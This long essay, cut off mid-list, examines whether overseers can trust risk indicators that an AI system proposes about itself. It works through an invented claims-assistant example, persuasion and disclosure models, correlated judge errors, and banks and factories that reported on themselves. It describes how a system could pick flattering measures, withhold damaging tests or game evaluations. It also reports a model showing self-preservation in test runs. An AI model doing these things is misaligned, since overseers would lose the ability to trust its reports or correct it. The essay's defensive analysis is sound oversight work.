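# Can overseers trust risk indicators designed by the system under review?

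## What it means for an AI system to propose its own risk indicators

A risk indicator is a number or rating, together with a rule for interpreting it, that people use to track a risk they cannot observe directly. Researchers, regulators and developers have designed most of the indicators for AI systems, but a system can now do part of this work itself. An overseer, the person or body that must judge whether a system's risk is acceptable, can ask the system under review to suggest a measure of its own effects, write the code that computes it, or score the results.

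Suppose an AI system proposes a measure of its own risk, and the result is reassuring. Even if the records are real and the arithmetic is right, the overseer still has to decide how much weight to give the result, because the system helped choose what would count as evidence about itself.

### The override rate, an invented example

A government agency uses an AI assistant to draft decisions on disability claims. A caseworker reads each draft and either approves it or changes it. An inspector worries that caseworkers lean on the assistant too heavily and let its mistakes through into final decisions, and asks the assistant to propose a measure of that risk. The assistant proposes the override rate, the share of drafts that caseworkers change. In one quarter it produced 10,000 drafts, of which caseworkers changed 400:

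override rate = 400 / 10,000 = 4%

The assistant calls the risk low. It reasons that a caseworker who finds a mistake changes the draft. Because caseworkers changed few drafts, it concludes that the drafts contained few mistakes and that there was little for anyone to miss.

The agency, the assistant and the figures are invented, but the setting is close to real plans. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) paid over $195 billion in disability benefits in the 2025 fiscal year. In *VA Disability Benefits*, testimony to Congress from the Government Accountability Office, Thomas (2026) reported that the department expects generative AI to take on claims work as far as "preliminary adjudication". The VA also has override records, because its claims software shows staff automatic warnings that they can override when a warning does not fit the evidence or current policy. In *Review of VBA’s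 Process for System Overrides* (2026), the department's inspector general (VA OIG) reported 50,800 overrides in six months of 2024 and examined a sample of them. Those staff were overriding rule-based warnings, not AI drafts, but the review shows that an agency can keep such records and that someone outside the claims office can examine them.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends a measure much like the override rate. It suggests checking how often staff reject or correct a model's outputs, to test whether human supervision is real. It adds that a high correction rate does not prove good supervision, so someone must also review individual cases. The paper uses the rate to judge the staff, so a high rate is an encouraging sign of active supervision, whereas the invented assistant uses it to judge its own drafts, for which a low rate is better.

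Over-reliance is the *construct* in this example, the thing the inspector wants to measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought this use of the word from the social sciences into the study of computer systems. Its constructs include socioeconomic status and a defendant's risk of reoffending, which people can't observe and have to infer from observable things such as income or arrests. The override rate is the *indicator*. The *primitive components* are the raw records used to compute it: the drafts, the final decisions, the log of changes and the timestamps.

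### Seven stages at which the system may take part

"The AI designed the indicator" can mean many things, because building an indicator and reading it takes at least seven separate decisions.

| Stage | What someone has to decide | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the risk | Which harm or tendency matters | Over-reliance, and not delay or unequal treatment of claimants |
| Choosing the measurable stand-in | Which observable thing will represent the risk | The share of drafts that caseworkers change |
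| Selecting data | Which records to include | All 10,000 drafts from one quarter |
| Writing the code | How to turn records into a number | A script that compares each draft with the final decision |
| Scoring | How to classify each case | Whether a corrected spelling counts as a change |
| Setting the threshold | Which readings are acceptable | The level below which the rate counts as low |
| Interpreting the result | What the reading means for the decision at hand | "4%, so the risk is low" |

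In this example, the inspector named the risk, and the assistant chose a proxy for it and interpreted the result. Either of them, or a clerk, could have done the counting.

Real projects split the work in similar ways. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, December 2025) presents a tool that generates tests of a model's behaviour. A researcher describes the behaviour, such as self-preservation, and may add example transcripts. An AI agent expands the description into an account of what to measure and why. Another agent writes scenarios likely to bring the behaviour out, and the tool runs them against the target model with an AI playing the user. A separate language model, called a judge, then rates each transcript from 0 to 10. In the results published with the tool, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, counted the behaviour as present at a rating of 7 or more. People named the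 risk and could adjust the set-up after looking at sample tests, while models produced the data, scored it and did much of the work of choosing the stand-in for the risk. The system under review can also help with the code, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) discloses for Claude Opus 4.6.

In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a language model more of the choice of stand-in. Their method starts with a description of a task, such as planning a trip, and fewer than 100 human ratings of past outputs. The model writes 17 candidate measures by default. The method adds 48 existing measures, narrows the pool, and fits a regression that gives the most weight to the candidates that best predict the human ratings.

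### Why the risk and the stand-in are the hard parts to check

An overseer who doubts the figure of 400 can recheck it, or have someone else do so, by rerunning the code, drawing a different sample or relabeling a few hundred cases by hand. These checks will reveal any discrepancy in the figure, but they can't show whether the share of changed drafts is a good stand-in for over-reliance.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make this distinction between conceptual disputes (does the definition capture what people care about?) and operational ones (do the instruments measure what the definition specifies?). Their example is measuring how much of a model's output demeans social groups. The evaluators list linguistic patterns, such as likening a group to animals or to a disease, and count how often each occurs. An outside audit might then find a bug that leaves one pattern out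 of the total. That is an operational fault, and there is little to argue about once it is found. But the list might also lack a pattern that members of the group would have included, such as calling people with disabilities "inspirational". An audit of the code will not find this conceptual fault, because the code correctly implements the definition.

The second fault is harder to catch, partly because the records contain no sign of it. A checker has to think of the missing item unprompted, and a well-made list of the other items does not help. There are also no universally agreed labels for abstract concepts against which to test the measurements, as Wallach and colleagues point out.

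A mistake in defining an indicator remains even if the data and calculations are correct. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of a hiring tool that represents "employee quality" by past salary, averaged over three years. The payroll data can be complete and the average exact, but the tool's measure of quality will still reproduce existing gender and racial pay gaps. Jacobs and Wallach discuss a case reported by Human Rights Watch involving Britain's Universal Credit benefit. The system added up a claimant's wages over a rolling one-month period. Someone paid £1,000 on March 30 and £1,000 on April 29 could therefore appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit, even though both payments were real and the sum was correct.

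The later stages still require judgment. Thresholds in particular often have a weak basis. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) found that many measures used in AI ethics come without guidance for setting meaningful thresholds. Still, an overseer who disagrees with the system's threshold can set a different one and keep the 4% figure, while an overseer who rejects the stand-in has to discard the figure and start again, which may require records that nobody has kept.

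One reasonable objection is that a short definition is easier to examine than a thousand lines of code. Anyone can read "the share of drafts that caseworkers change" and form a view. Wallach and colleagues similarly argue that if evaluators write out their definition separately from the instruments, people who could never audit software can join the debate. In the example, a claimants' association could do so. But people who can join the debate may still be unable to settle it, and Wallach and colleagues say that AI researchers often go straight from a broad idea to an instrument, which leaves outsiders no written definition to examine.

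Ryan and colleagues could test the measures in *AutoMetrics* because they had human ratings to check them against. On those tests, the method generally beat a language model judging on its own, but its agreement with the human ratings was modest. In the better of their two main set-ups, the rank correlation (1 would mean identical ordering, 0 no relation) ran from about 0.15 to 0.38 across five tasks. They write that it is difficult to quantify directly whether a measure represents its intended construct, and they publish reports and the judge model's reasoning for users to inspect. People can readily rate a travel plan, but nobody has comparable ratings for over-reliance, since a caseworker who has missed a mistake does not know to report it.

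### Designed by the system or by its developer

A risk indicator proposed by an AI system differs from one proposed by the system's developer, although both come from an interested party. The developer is a company with revenue at stake, so its staff can choose a flattering measure on purpose, and a regulator can question them under oath or fine the company. An AI system may propose the same measure without intending to flatter itself. The assistant might propose the override rate because the phrase is common in its training text, or because the log has a column for changes. *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, similarly distinguishes between developers deliberately building a system that behaves differently under test and models coming to optimise for test conditions without anyone directing them to.

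Banks, factories and carmakers have supplied their own measurements to regulators for decades, and the results are evidence about AI developers. They apply to AI systems only by analogy, and only to the extent that the problems came from who controlled the measurement rather than from a wish for profit. Research on tests that language models write and score is evidence about the systems themselves, but it is newer and comes largely from laboratory settings.

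Many real cases are mixtures. In the *Bloom* results, Anthropic's staff chose four behaviours, and Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.1 served as evaluator throughout for 16 models, including rivals' products, other Claude models and Opus 4.1 itself. Opus 4.1 did not do well on everything, showing self-preservation in about 85% of its test runs. The operator of a system can also be the interested party. Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026) reports that VA officials told lawmakers that wider use of AI in claims processing had not coincided with more errors, which Democrats dispute. That reassurance came from the agency using the software, not from the software or its developer.

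### Why overseers ask at all

Overseers have practical reasons to involve a system in its own evaluation, even though excluding it would be the obvious precaution. The plainest reason is cost. Ryan and colleagues describe human evaluation as the gold standard for open-ended tasks but too costly and slow to repeat for every prototype. Government overseers also lack staff with AI expertise, a shortage Thomas described to Congress as severe. Meanwhile, the VA's count of its own AI uses rose from 40 in 2023 to 367 in December 2025. Checking can fall behind as a result. In a 2026 review of automated decisions on death benefits, VA OIG found that the VA checked the quality of automated claims less rigorously than that of traditional ones. At least 2% of the automated decisions contained legal errors.

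Tests need to be developed quickly because they become outdated when models grow too capable for them or the questions leak into training data. Anthropic reports that the four *Bloom* evaluations took only a few days to conceive, refine and generate. A regulator that needs a year to commission a test may receive it after the model has been replaced.

The third attraction is that the system has access to its own records. The assistant in the example can search all 10,000 drafts, find out which events the software logs, and suggest a measure that a newcomer to the agency would miss. This knowledge of the files is useful, but an overseer should not assume that the system also knows its own faults. Thomas notes that even the designers of generative AI may not fully understand how it produces its outputs, which limits how well users and the VA can detect errors.

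### Goodhart's law and the order of the checks

Even a good indicator can lose its meaning once someone optimises for it, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that people who know how others assess them start to work towards the measure and away from the goal behind it. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* argues that AI makes the problem worse, because test results can feed directly into a model's training without anyone having to work out how to game the test. If the developer trained the next version of the assistant to produce drafts that caseworkers leave alone, the override rate would fall whether the drafts became more accurate or their mistakes became harder to spot.

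Goodhart's law describes how a measure becomes less reliable after people adopt it. The choice of measure can also mislead before anyone has optimised for the measure. That problem comes next, followed by the record of firms that measured themselves and the research on tests written by language models.

The overseer's checks follow an order meant to save effort. The overseer first checks whether the override rate measures over-reliance at all, because recomputing a number that measures something else is wasted work. The second check is pre-registration, which means that someone recorded the indicator, the data, the analysis and the threshold, with a date, before seeing the results. The third is independent replication, in which someone tries to reproduce the 4% from the drafts and decisions without using the assistant's code, labels or judgement. It makes sense to decide how far the figure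 should influence whether the agency keeps the assistant, restricts it or switches it off only after these checks.

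## Why the choice of measure matters even when the data are honest

An indicator computed correctly from accurate records can still mislead an overseer. Its designer may have picked it because it tends to produce approvals. It may be the most reassuring of several candidates, even if nobody intended to reassure the overseer. Or it may miss the same faults that the system misses. A short calculation for each case shows how large the effect can get.

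### A test chosen to win approval

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) ask whether one person can benefit from choosing what another learns, even when the other is perfectly rational, knows exactly how the evidence was gathered and gets a truthful report of it. Their example is a prosecutor who always wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both initially believe there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and the judge will convict if the evidence makes guilt at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but he must by law report everything he finds.

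Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty. If an investigation always uncovered the truth, the judge would convict only those 30. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from a less thorough investigation, one that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Anyone who looks guilty then has a 50% chance of being guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts 60 people. She knows that 70 of the 100 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, but given the evidence in front of her, she still has no reason to decide differently.

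The same reasoning applies to approving an AI system. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 70% chance that a system is safe, and approves only at 90% or more. Without a test, the overseer rejects it. A designer who wants approval will choose a test that passes every safe system and as many unsafe ones as the 90% bar allows. If *x* is the share of unsafe systems that pass:

0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30*x*) = 0.90, so *x* = 25.9%

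chance of approval = 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.259 = 77.8%

The overseer gains nothing from this test. A 90% bar makes sense for an overseer who thinks that approving an unsafe system does nine times as much harm as approving a safe one does good. Out of 1,000 systems, the test passes 700 safe ones, which do 700 units of good, and about 78 unsafe ones, which do about 700 units of harm. The overseer would do equally well by rejecting all 1,000, while a perfect test would keep the full 700 units of good. The designer gains little, since this test raises the approval rate by less than eight percentage points over the 70% that a perfect test would approve.

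Most unsafe assistants could fail on the override rate, because caseworkers would catch their clumsy mistakes and the rate would rise. But some unsafe assistants make mistakes that read well, so caseworkers would leave those drafts alone and the rate would stay low. If about a quarter of unsafe assistants are of this kind, and safe ones always score low, the override rate is the designer's ideal test even though nobody has falsified a record.

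The designer benefits here because the decision is yes or no and the overseer would say no without a test. If the overseer had started out 92% confident, the designer would have done best with a test that reveals nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other way of communicating would win the designer more approvals, so 77.8% is the highest possible approval rate, provided the overseer reasons correctly from those starting figures.

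An overseer can recover some of the value by announcing a stricter bar than the consequences of error justify. If the overseer requires 95% confidence that a system is safe, the designer's best test passes only 12.3% of unsafe systems, and the overseer's net gain per 1,000 systems rises from zero to about 368 units. This works only if a test that accurate exists and the overseer actually rejects a system that reaches 93%.

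This analysis assumes that the designer prefers one verdict, as a developer plainly does. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) puts an AI system in the designer's position because it may know more than its user and have different incentives, but the mathematics can't show that any particular system cares whether it gets approved. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) sees a lot of room for game-theoretic models of AI evaluation, but warns that they can mislead practitioners who take them at face value. It suggests using them to probe the arguments people use to infer safety from test results. Used that way, the 25.9% shows how bad a test can be even when its design is fully public and every result is true, but it doesn't estimate how bad real tests are. A test with those pass rates would produce the same approvals if its designer had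 arrived at it by accident, so the designer's preference only affects how often an overseer should expect to encounter such a test.

### The most favourable of many candidates

Suppose the claims assistant has no stake in the outcome of the review. It drafts ten possible measures of over-reliance, runs them all on the records and proposes the one with the cleanest result, which happens to be the lowest. Or suppose the agency keeps asking for alternatives until a measure raises no alarm. Even if each measure is right on average, the lowest of the ten readings will tend to be too low, because a measure is more likely to come out lowest when its error is downward.

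Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe the general problem: when people choose the option with the best estimate, it disappoints them on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their illustration, in which three options are all truly worth zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. The same calculation gives the bias for other numbers of equally noisy, independent candidates:

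| Number of candidates | Expected bias of the most favourable one, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

If the true risk score is 50 and each candidate measure is typically off by 10 points, the lowest of ten scores will be about 35 on average, and the lowest of twenty about 31. Most of the understatement comes from the first ten or so candidates.

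The effect on a pass-or-fail decision is more severe. If a system's true risk is one standard deviation above the acceptable limit, a single indicator will wrongly put it under the limit 16% of the time. With ten candidate indicators, the chance that at least one does so is 82%, and with twenty it is 97%. Anyone who recomputes the chosen indicator from the same records will also find the system under the limit.

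Language models make candidate measures easy to generate. The method of Ryan and colleagues generates 17 by default, and the most favourable of 17 would be off by about 1.79 standard deviations. They select candidates by agreement with human ratings, which avoids this particular bias, but an overseer measuring over-reliance has no such ratings.

The table probably overstates the bias for measures that come from one set of records. Ten candidates computed from the same log share part of their error, and the shared part doesn't affect which of them reads lowest. If the errors correlate at 0.5, the bias for ten candidates falls from 1.54 standard deviations to 1.09. Smith and Winkler (2007) note in a correction to their paper that the disappointment also shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart, because the option chosen is then more often the best one. This doesn't apply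 to indicators, since ten measures of one risk all estimate the same true value. If some of them persistently read low, that is a further error, and choosing the lowest reading favours those measures too.

An overseer who knew the number of candidate measures, their noise and their correlation could subtract the bias. The overseer can estimate the noise from the records, but usually can't tell how many candidates were discarded unless someone kept a list.

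### Faults that the system and its checker both miss

A *shared blind spot* is a fault that a system and its checker both miss because they err in the same way. Suppose the claims assistant misreads the rule that sets the date from which a benefit is payable. Some of its drafts carry the wrong date, and a few caseworkers correct it. The inspector then asks the assistant to sort the caseworkers' changes into real corrections and matters of style. Without intending to hide anything, the assistant misreads the rule again and classifies the corrected dates as matters of style.

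The obvious remedy is a second checker, but how much that helps depends on how far the two checkers' errors overlap. Suppose each misses 20% of faults. If their errors are independent, both miss a given fault 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of the time. If the errors have correlation ρ and each checker misses a share *p* of faults, the formula is:

both miss = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.20 and ρ = 0.5, this gives 0.04 + 0.08 = 12%, three times the 4% expected if the checkers were independent. With ρ = 1, it gives 20%, so the second checker adds nothing.

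Assuming that the checkers miss faults independently leads to a larger relative error as the checkers get better. If each misses only 1% of faults and the correlation is still 0.5, both miss about 0.5%. That is far fewer faults than before, but about fifty times the 0.01% predicted by multiplying the two miss rates together.

Language models tend to make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of over 350 models. In one set of 71 models answering multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third expected by chance. The wrong answers of more accurate models matched more often, even when the models had different developers and architectures. This overlap also distorts grading, because a model that grades others by its own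 answers gives credit for the mistakes it shares with them.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models that judge which of two responses is better. Their main panel had ten judges, made by prompting five small open-weight models (models that anyone can download) in two ways each. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.206, so by a standard formula the panel was worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5 independent judges. The researchers also tested three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. These were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

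Some of this overlap may come from errors in the reference labels. If a label is wrong, two judges that are both right will count as sharing an error. Hossain and colleagues checked this by randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels, and the average correlation in the panel of ten rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But those judges were weak and made many errors of their own. For judges that err on only 8% of items, wrong labels on 2% or 3% of items could produce a fair part of the measured correlation, so the 0.56 is less reliable than the 0.21.

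It is also unclear why the judges err together. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors correlated even with those of a specialised decision model, which is a different kind of judge. It lists possible causes, including over-literal reading, unwritten conventions, similar training and disagreement among the human raters, but reports that its data can't distinguish between them. The cause matters to an overseer because similar training is harder to fix than an unwritten convention, which can easily be written down.

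A weaker model can give a better second opinion than a stronger one. Hossain and colleagues found that errors correlated at only about 0.07 between a leading model and a small open-weight one. Their averages imply that a small model, which was right just 66% of the time, would repeat roughly 43% of a leading model's errors, while another leading model would repeat about 50%. But the small model would also be wrong about many items that the leading model got right, and someone would have to sort those out.

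### Does it matter who proposed the measure?

One objection is that a measure's origin doesn't affect its validity. A thermometer gives the same reading no matter who bought it, and dismissing an indicator because the system under review proposed it looks like judging an argument by who made it.

The objection is right if the overseer already knows the indicator's error rates. The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow knows that the prosecutor chose the investigation to suit himself, but this doesn't change her verdict because she also knows how often his investigation makes an innocent person look guilty. Likewise, a test that passes every safe system and 25.9% of unsafe ones leaves the overseer 90% confident that a passing system is safe, whether a rival, a regulator or the system itself designed the test.

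Overseers seldom know those rates, and then the origin is evidence about them. Suppose again that 70% of systems are safe and approval needs 90%. The overseer sees a test that passes all safe systems but can't tell whether it is strict, passing 5% of unsafe systems, or lax, passing 50%. From a disinterested designer, the overseer would expect a strict test 80% of the time. From a designer with a stake in the result, only 20% of the time. A pass then means:

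- disinterested designer: unsafe systems pass 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14% of the time, so the system is safe with probability 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.14) = 94%
- interested designer: unsafe systems pass 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 50% = 41% of the time, so the system is safe with probability 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.41) = 85%

The overseer should approve in one case and refuse in the other, even though the test and the result are the same. The figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the test's origin changes what the overseer should expect of it. The overseer is justified in ignoring the origin only after measuring the error rates directly, for example with a *known-case test*, which runs the indicator on systems or records already known to have the fault. The objection is then correct, at least for cases like the ones tested.

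Its advantage is limited to interpreting results, though, and someone still has to choose which test to run. An overseer who interprets the 25.9% test perfectly does no better than one who rejects everything. A more informative test might have been available on request, but a designer with a stake in the verdict has little reason to mention it.

### Can a sceptical overseer force full disclosure?

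A more optimistic objection is that the overseer can solve the problem by treating everything the system leaves out as bad news, because the system then does best to leave nothing out.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the idea with boxes of apples. A buyer knows that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and that the seller has counted them and can't lie. A seller who says nothing must have an empty box, because a seller with even three apples would gain by saying "at least three". A seller who says "at least six" must have exactly six, for the same reason. So sellers might as well give the exact count. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who may conceal data but can't misreport it, and names a regulated firm facing its regulator as another case. Economists call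 this *unravelling*. The sellers with the best goods do better by disclosing, then the next best do, and so on down.

Unravelling would be a good answer to the best-of-ten problem, but it depends on several conditions, some of which AI oversight meets poorly. The inspector could demand every measure the assistant computed and assume the worst about any that were missing. With all ten readings available, nobody would have to rely on the lowest.

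The claims have to be verifiable. Grossman's counterexample is a doctor who announces, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world." Nobody can check this because "best" is undefined. An inspector can check the claim "Caseworkers changed 400 of 10,000 drafts", just as they could check a count of apples. But the inspector needs to know whether the risk of over-reliance is low, and a claim that it is low has the same problem as the doctor's boast.

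The seller must also know the count, and the buyer must know that the seller knows it. In Milgrom's version, the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." Without that, a seller with bad evidence can pretend to have none. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) traces this point to a 1985 paper by the economist Ronald Dye. Similarly, without logs of what the assistant ran, the inspector can't tell whether it never compared caseworkers' decisions with an independent review or did so and left out the result.

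*Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) studies a sender who decides in private what to find out. Suspicion is less useful in that case, because a system that avoided a damaging test has no damaging result to disclose. Suspicion doesn't help at all with a shared blind spot, because a system can't disclose a fault it doesn't recognise.

Disclosure does not undo persuasion either. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a version of their model in which the designer may conceal the result, provided that anything it reports is verifiable and the other side knows which test it ran. The possible outcomes are the same as in their original model. A suspicious overseer can therefore extract the result of the 25.9% test, but still has no other test to rely on.

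*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) points out that a cost of disclosing stops unravelling only if it outweighs what the sender gains by disclosing. The cost probably isn't that large for an assistant that can recompute its measures in seconds. The overseer's attention is scarcer. Milgrom shows that if a buyer can take in only a few of a salesman's facts, the salesman can be expected to report the most favourable ones. The buyer is not fooled, because he assumes that every fact he wasn't shown is no better than the worst one he was shown. An inspector would have to know how many measures there were to do the same.

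Yes-or-no decisions can also weaken the incentive to disclose exact results. Grossman's buyer will pay a little more for each extra apple, so each seller has a reason to prove the exact count. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2022) shows what can happen when the buyer has only a few possible responses. One of its examples carries over to safety approvals. Suppose systems' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, each system can prove any true statement about its score, and the overseer approves if the expected score is at least 0.75. If every system proved its exact score, a quarter would be approved. But all the systems above 0.5 can truthfully state that they score "at least 0.5". Their average is 0.75, so the overseer approves all of them, which is half of all systems. Those above 0.75 have no reason to prove more, because they are already approved.

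Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, prove that a sender who can only make verifiable claims does as well as one who commits to a test in advance, provided the receiver has two possible responses and the range of possible scores is wide enough. The range matters because if systems could only be safe or unsafe, and each could prove which it was, the safe ones would do so and overseers could infer that the rest were unsafe.

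Full disclosure remains possible even with a range of scores. Shishkin and colleagues find that full disclosure and heavy withholding can both be stable in the same setting. Which one occurs depends on how the overseer reads a vague claim. An overseer who takes "at least 0.5" to mean exactly 0.5 will reject it, so the systems above 0.75 will have to prove their scores. This scepticism can work if the overseer sticks to it and the systems expect the overseer to do so.

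People are often not that sceptical. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders chose to disclose favourable information and withhold unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers weren't suspicious enough when information was withheld. The inspector in the claims office would get little such feedback, since a mistake that both the caseworker and the indicator missed may be discovered only if the claimant appeals.

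## What happened when banks, factories and carmakers supplied their own measurements

Researchers have later checked some of the figures that firms supply to regulators against independent evidence, such as loan defaults, chimney readings by a second team, or exhaust from a car on an ordinary road. Unlike models of persuasion, these comparisons show how large the errors get in practice. They also show which remedies made a difference.

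In most cases a regulator defined the measure and the firm supplied the values. Four of the six cases come from the United States, where the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was the regulator for all but the banks.

| Case | Who chose the measure | Who produced the figures | What others compared them with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank loans, Germany | International bank regulators | The banks' models, with supervisors' approval | Actual defaults |
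| Bank trading, US, Canada and Europe | International bank regulators | The banks' models | Actual trading losses |
| Factory pollution, Gujarat | Indian regulators | Auditors whom the factories hired and paid | Repeat readings by a second team |
| Toxic releases, US | Congress and the EPA | The plants, often by estimate | Air monitors and digit patterns |
| Diesel cars, US | The EPA | The carmaker, in a laboratory | Readings on the road |
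| Power-plant sulphur, US | Congress and the EPA | Monitors that the plants ran | Parallel readings in the same chimney |

### Banks that estimated their own risk

A bank has to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. Capital is expensive, so banks generally prefer to hold less. Until 2007 the international Basel rules required the same capital for almost any corporate loan of a given size. Then a new version let large banks tie the requirement to their own estimate of how likely each borrower was to default within a year. Each bank built the model that produced these estimates, and a supervisor approved it once the bank had used it internally for at least three years.

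Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared those estimates with what borrowers later did. Their data came from the German central bank's loan register for 2008 to 2012 and covered the 45 German banks that had adopted the new approach. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had to estimate the risk of two groups of loans, but its estimates affected the capital requirement for only one of them.

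| | Average predicted default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate affected the capital requirement | 1.76% | 2.59% |
| Estimate did not affect it | 2.62% | 2.17% |

On average, the banks underestimated default risk only for loans where a lower estimate reduced the capital they needed. Differences between borrowers might have explained this, so Behn and colleagues also looked at firms that borrowed from two of these banks in the same year, with one loan where the estimate affected capital and one where it did not. The estimate for the same firm was 22–29% lower where it affected capital. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the unsecured part of the loans, an increase of 76%.

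Supervisors screened these models and held back weak ones. The approved models were slightly better than the others at telling risky borrowers from safe ones, but a model can rank borrowers well and still understate the risk of all of them.

The capital formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so lowering an estimate of default risk by a given amount saves a bank the most capital when the estimate is already low. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, the banks predicted that 0.06% would default and 0.53% did, about nine times as many. In the quarter with the highest estimates, actual defaults were 1.2 times the prediction. Honest errors would produce some of this difference, because sorting loans by their estimates puts the most optimistic mistakes in the "safest" group. But if the estimates had been right on average, the riskiest group would have defaulted less often than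 predicted, and it defaulted more often.

Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. Their best evidence that the banks knew about the risk is that the banks charged more interest where their risk estimates were too low, about 8.8% against 7.9%. However, the register doesn't record interest rates, so the researchers had to infer them for a small subset of loans. They also consider an explanation that doesn't require intent. If several banks compete for a borrower, the one with the most optimistic estimate tends to offer the best terms and win the loan, and only its estimate enters the register. The recorded risk estimates would then be biased low, as happens when the most favourable of many candidates is selected.

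Banks also use their own models to measure the risk of the securities they trade. The model estimates a daily loss that the bank should exceed on only one trading day in 100, and the capital requirement depends on that figure. Outsiders can check it by counting the days with larger losses, known as breaches. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank with an accurate model should average about 0.63 breaches a quarter, however risky its trading is.

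In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) collected 497 quarterly reports from 16 large commercial banks between 2002 and 2013. The reports averaged 0.54 breaches, which looks healthy, but the average was 0.09 from 2002 to 2006 and 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. An overseer who checked only the long-run average would have missed the period when the figures were worst.

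Even risk models built in good faith can fail in a market crash. To separate such failures from under-reporting, Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank started a quarter with equity one standard deviation lower, it had about 1.17 more breaches that quarter. Banks with low equity gain the most from reporting a low risk figure, and any penalty comes later, because regulators raise the capital requirement only after more than four breaches in a year. Banks just past that limit, which had already incurred much of the penalty, had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. Some of that gap could reflect bad models rather than under-reporting, since banks with bad models are more likely to cross the limit. Sizova also found under-reporting in a larger data set.

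Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that most banks tested their risk models against profit figures that included fees and commissions. Fee income offsets trading losses, so fewer days count as breaches and a faulty model can pass. Comparing predictions with outcomes is much less useful if the party under review also prepares the outcome figures.

Behn and colleagues doubt that supervisors would solve the problem by building the models themselves, because banks would adapt their behaviour to the supervisor's model and make it less accurate, as Goodhart's law predicts. In 2017 regulators instead agreed on an *output floor*. A bank calculates its total capital requirement with its own models and again with a standard formula, and the result can't fall below 72.5% of the standard figure. If the formula gives €100 million, the bank has to meet a requirement of €72.5 million, whether its own models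 give €50 million or €40 million.

The floor limits how much a bank can gain from a model that understates risk, but it doesn't make the model more accurate. It also penalises a bank whose loans really are that safe, and banks still have an incentive to understate risk until they reach the 72.5% floor. In the German case, loans under the approved models had an average risk weight, the figure that determines their capital requirement, about 80% as high as that of the loans still under the standard approach. The two groups were not identical and the floor applies to a bank's total, but the comparison suggests that much of the understatement could have stayed above the floor. The same reforms set a minimum default estimate of 0.05% for corporate borrowers, which would have had little effect on a group whose default probability banks estimated at 0.06% on average.

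Nobody can yet say whether the floor has made reported risk more accurate. The European Union is phasing it in from 2025 to 2030, and US agencies were still proposing changes to their capital rules in March 2026, according to a post on Columbia Law School's blog.

### Factories that hired their own auditors

The best evidence on a remedy comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit with readings from three visits. Each factory chose its own auditor and paid about 24,000 rupees on average. Most were textile factories, where a proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors probably never took the readings.

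With the state's pollution regulator, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised experiment on 473 factories. About half kept the existing system. For the rest, four things changed:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
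- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeats.

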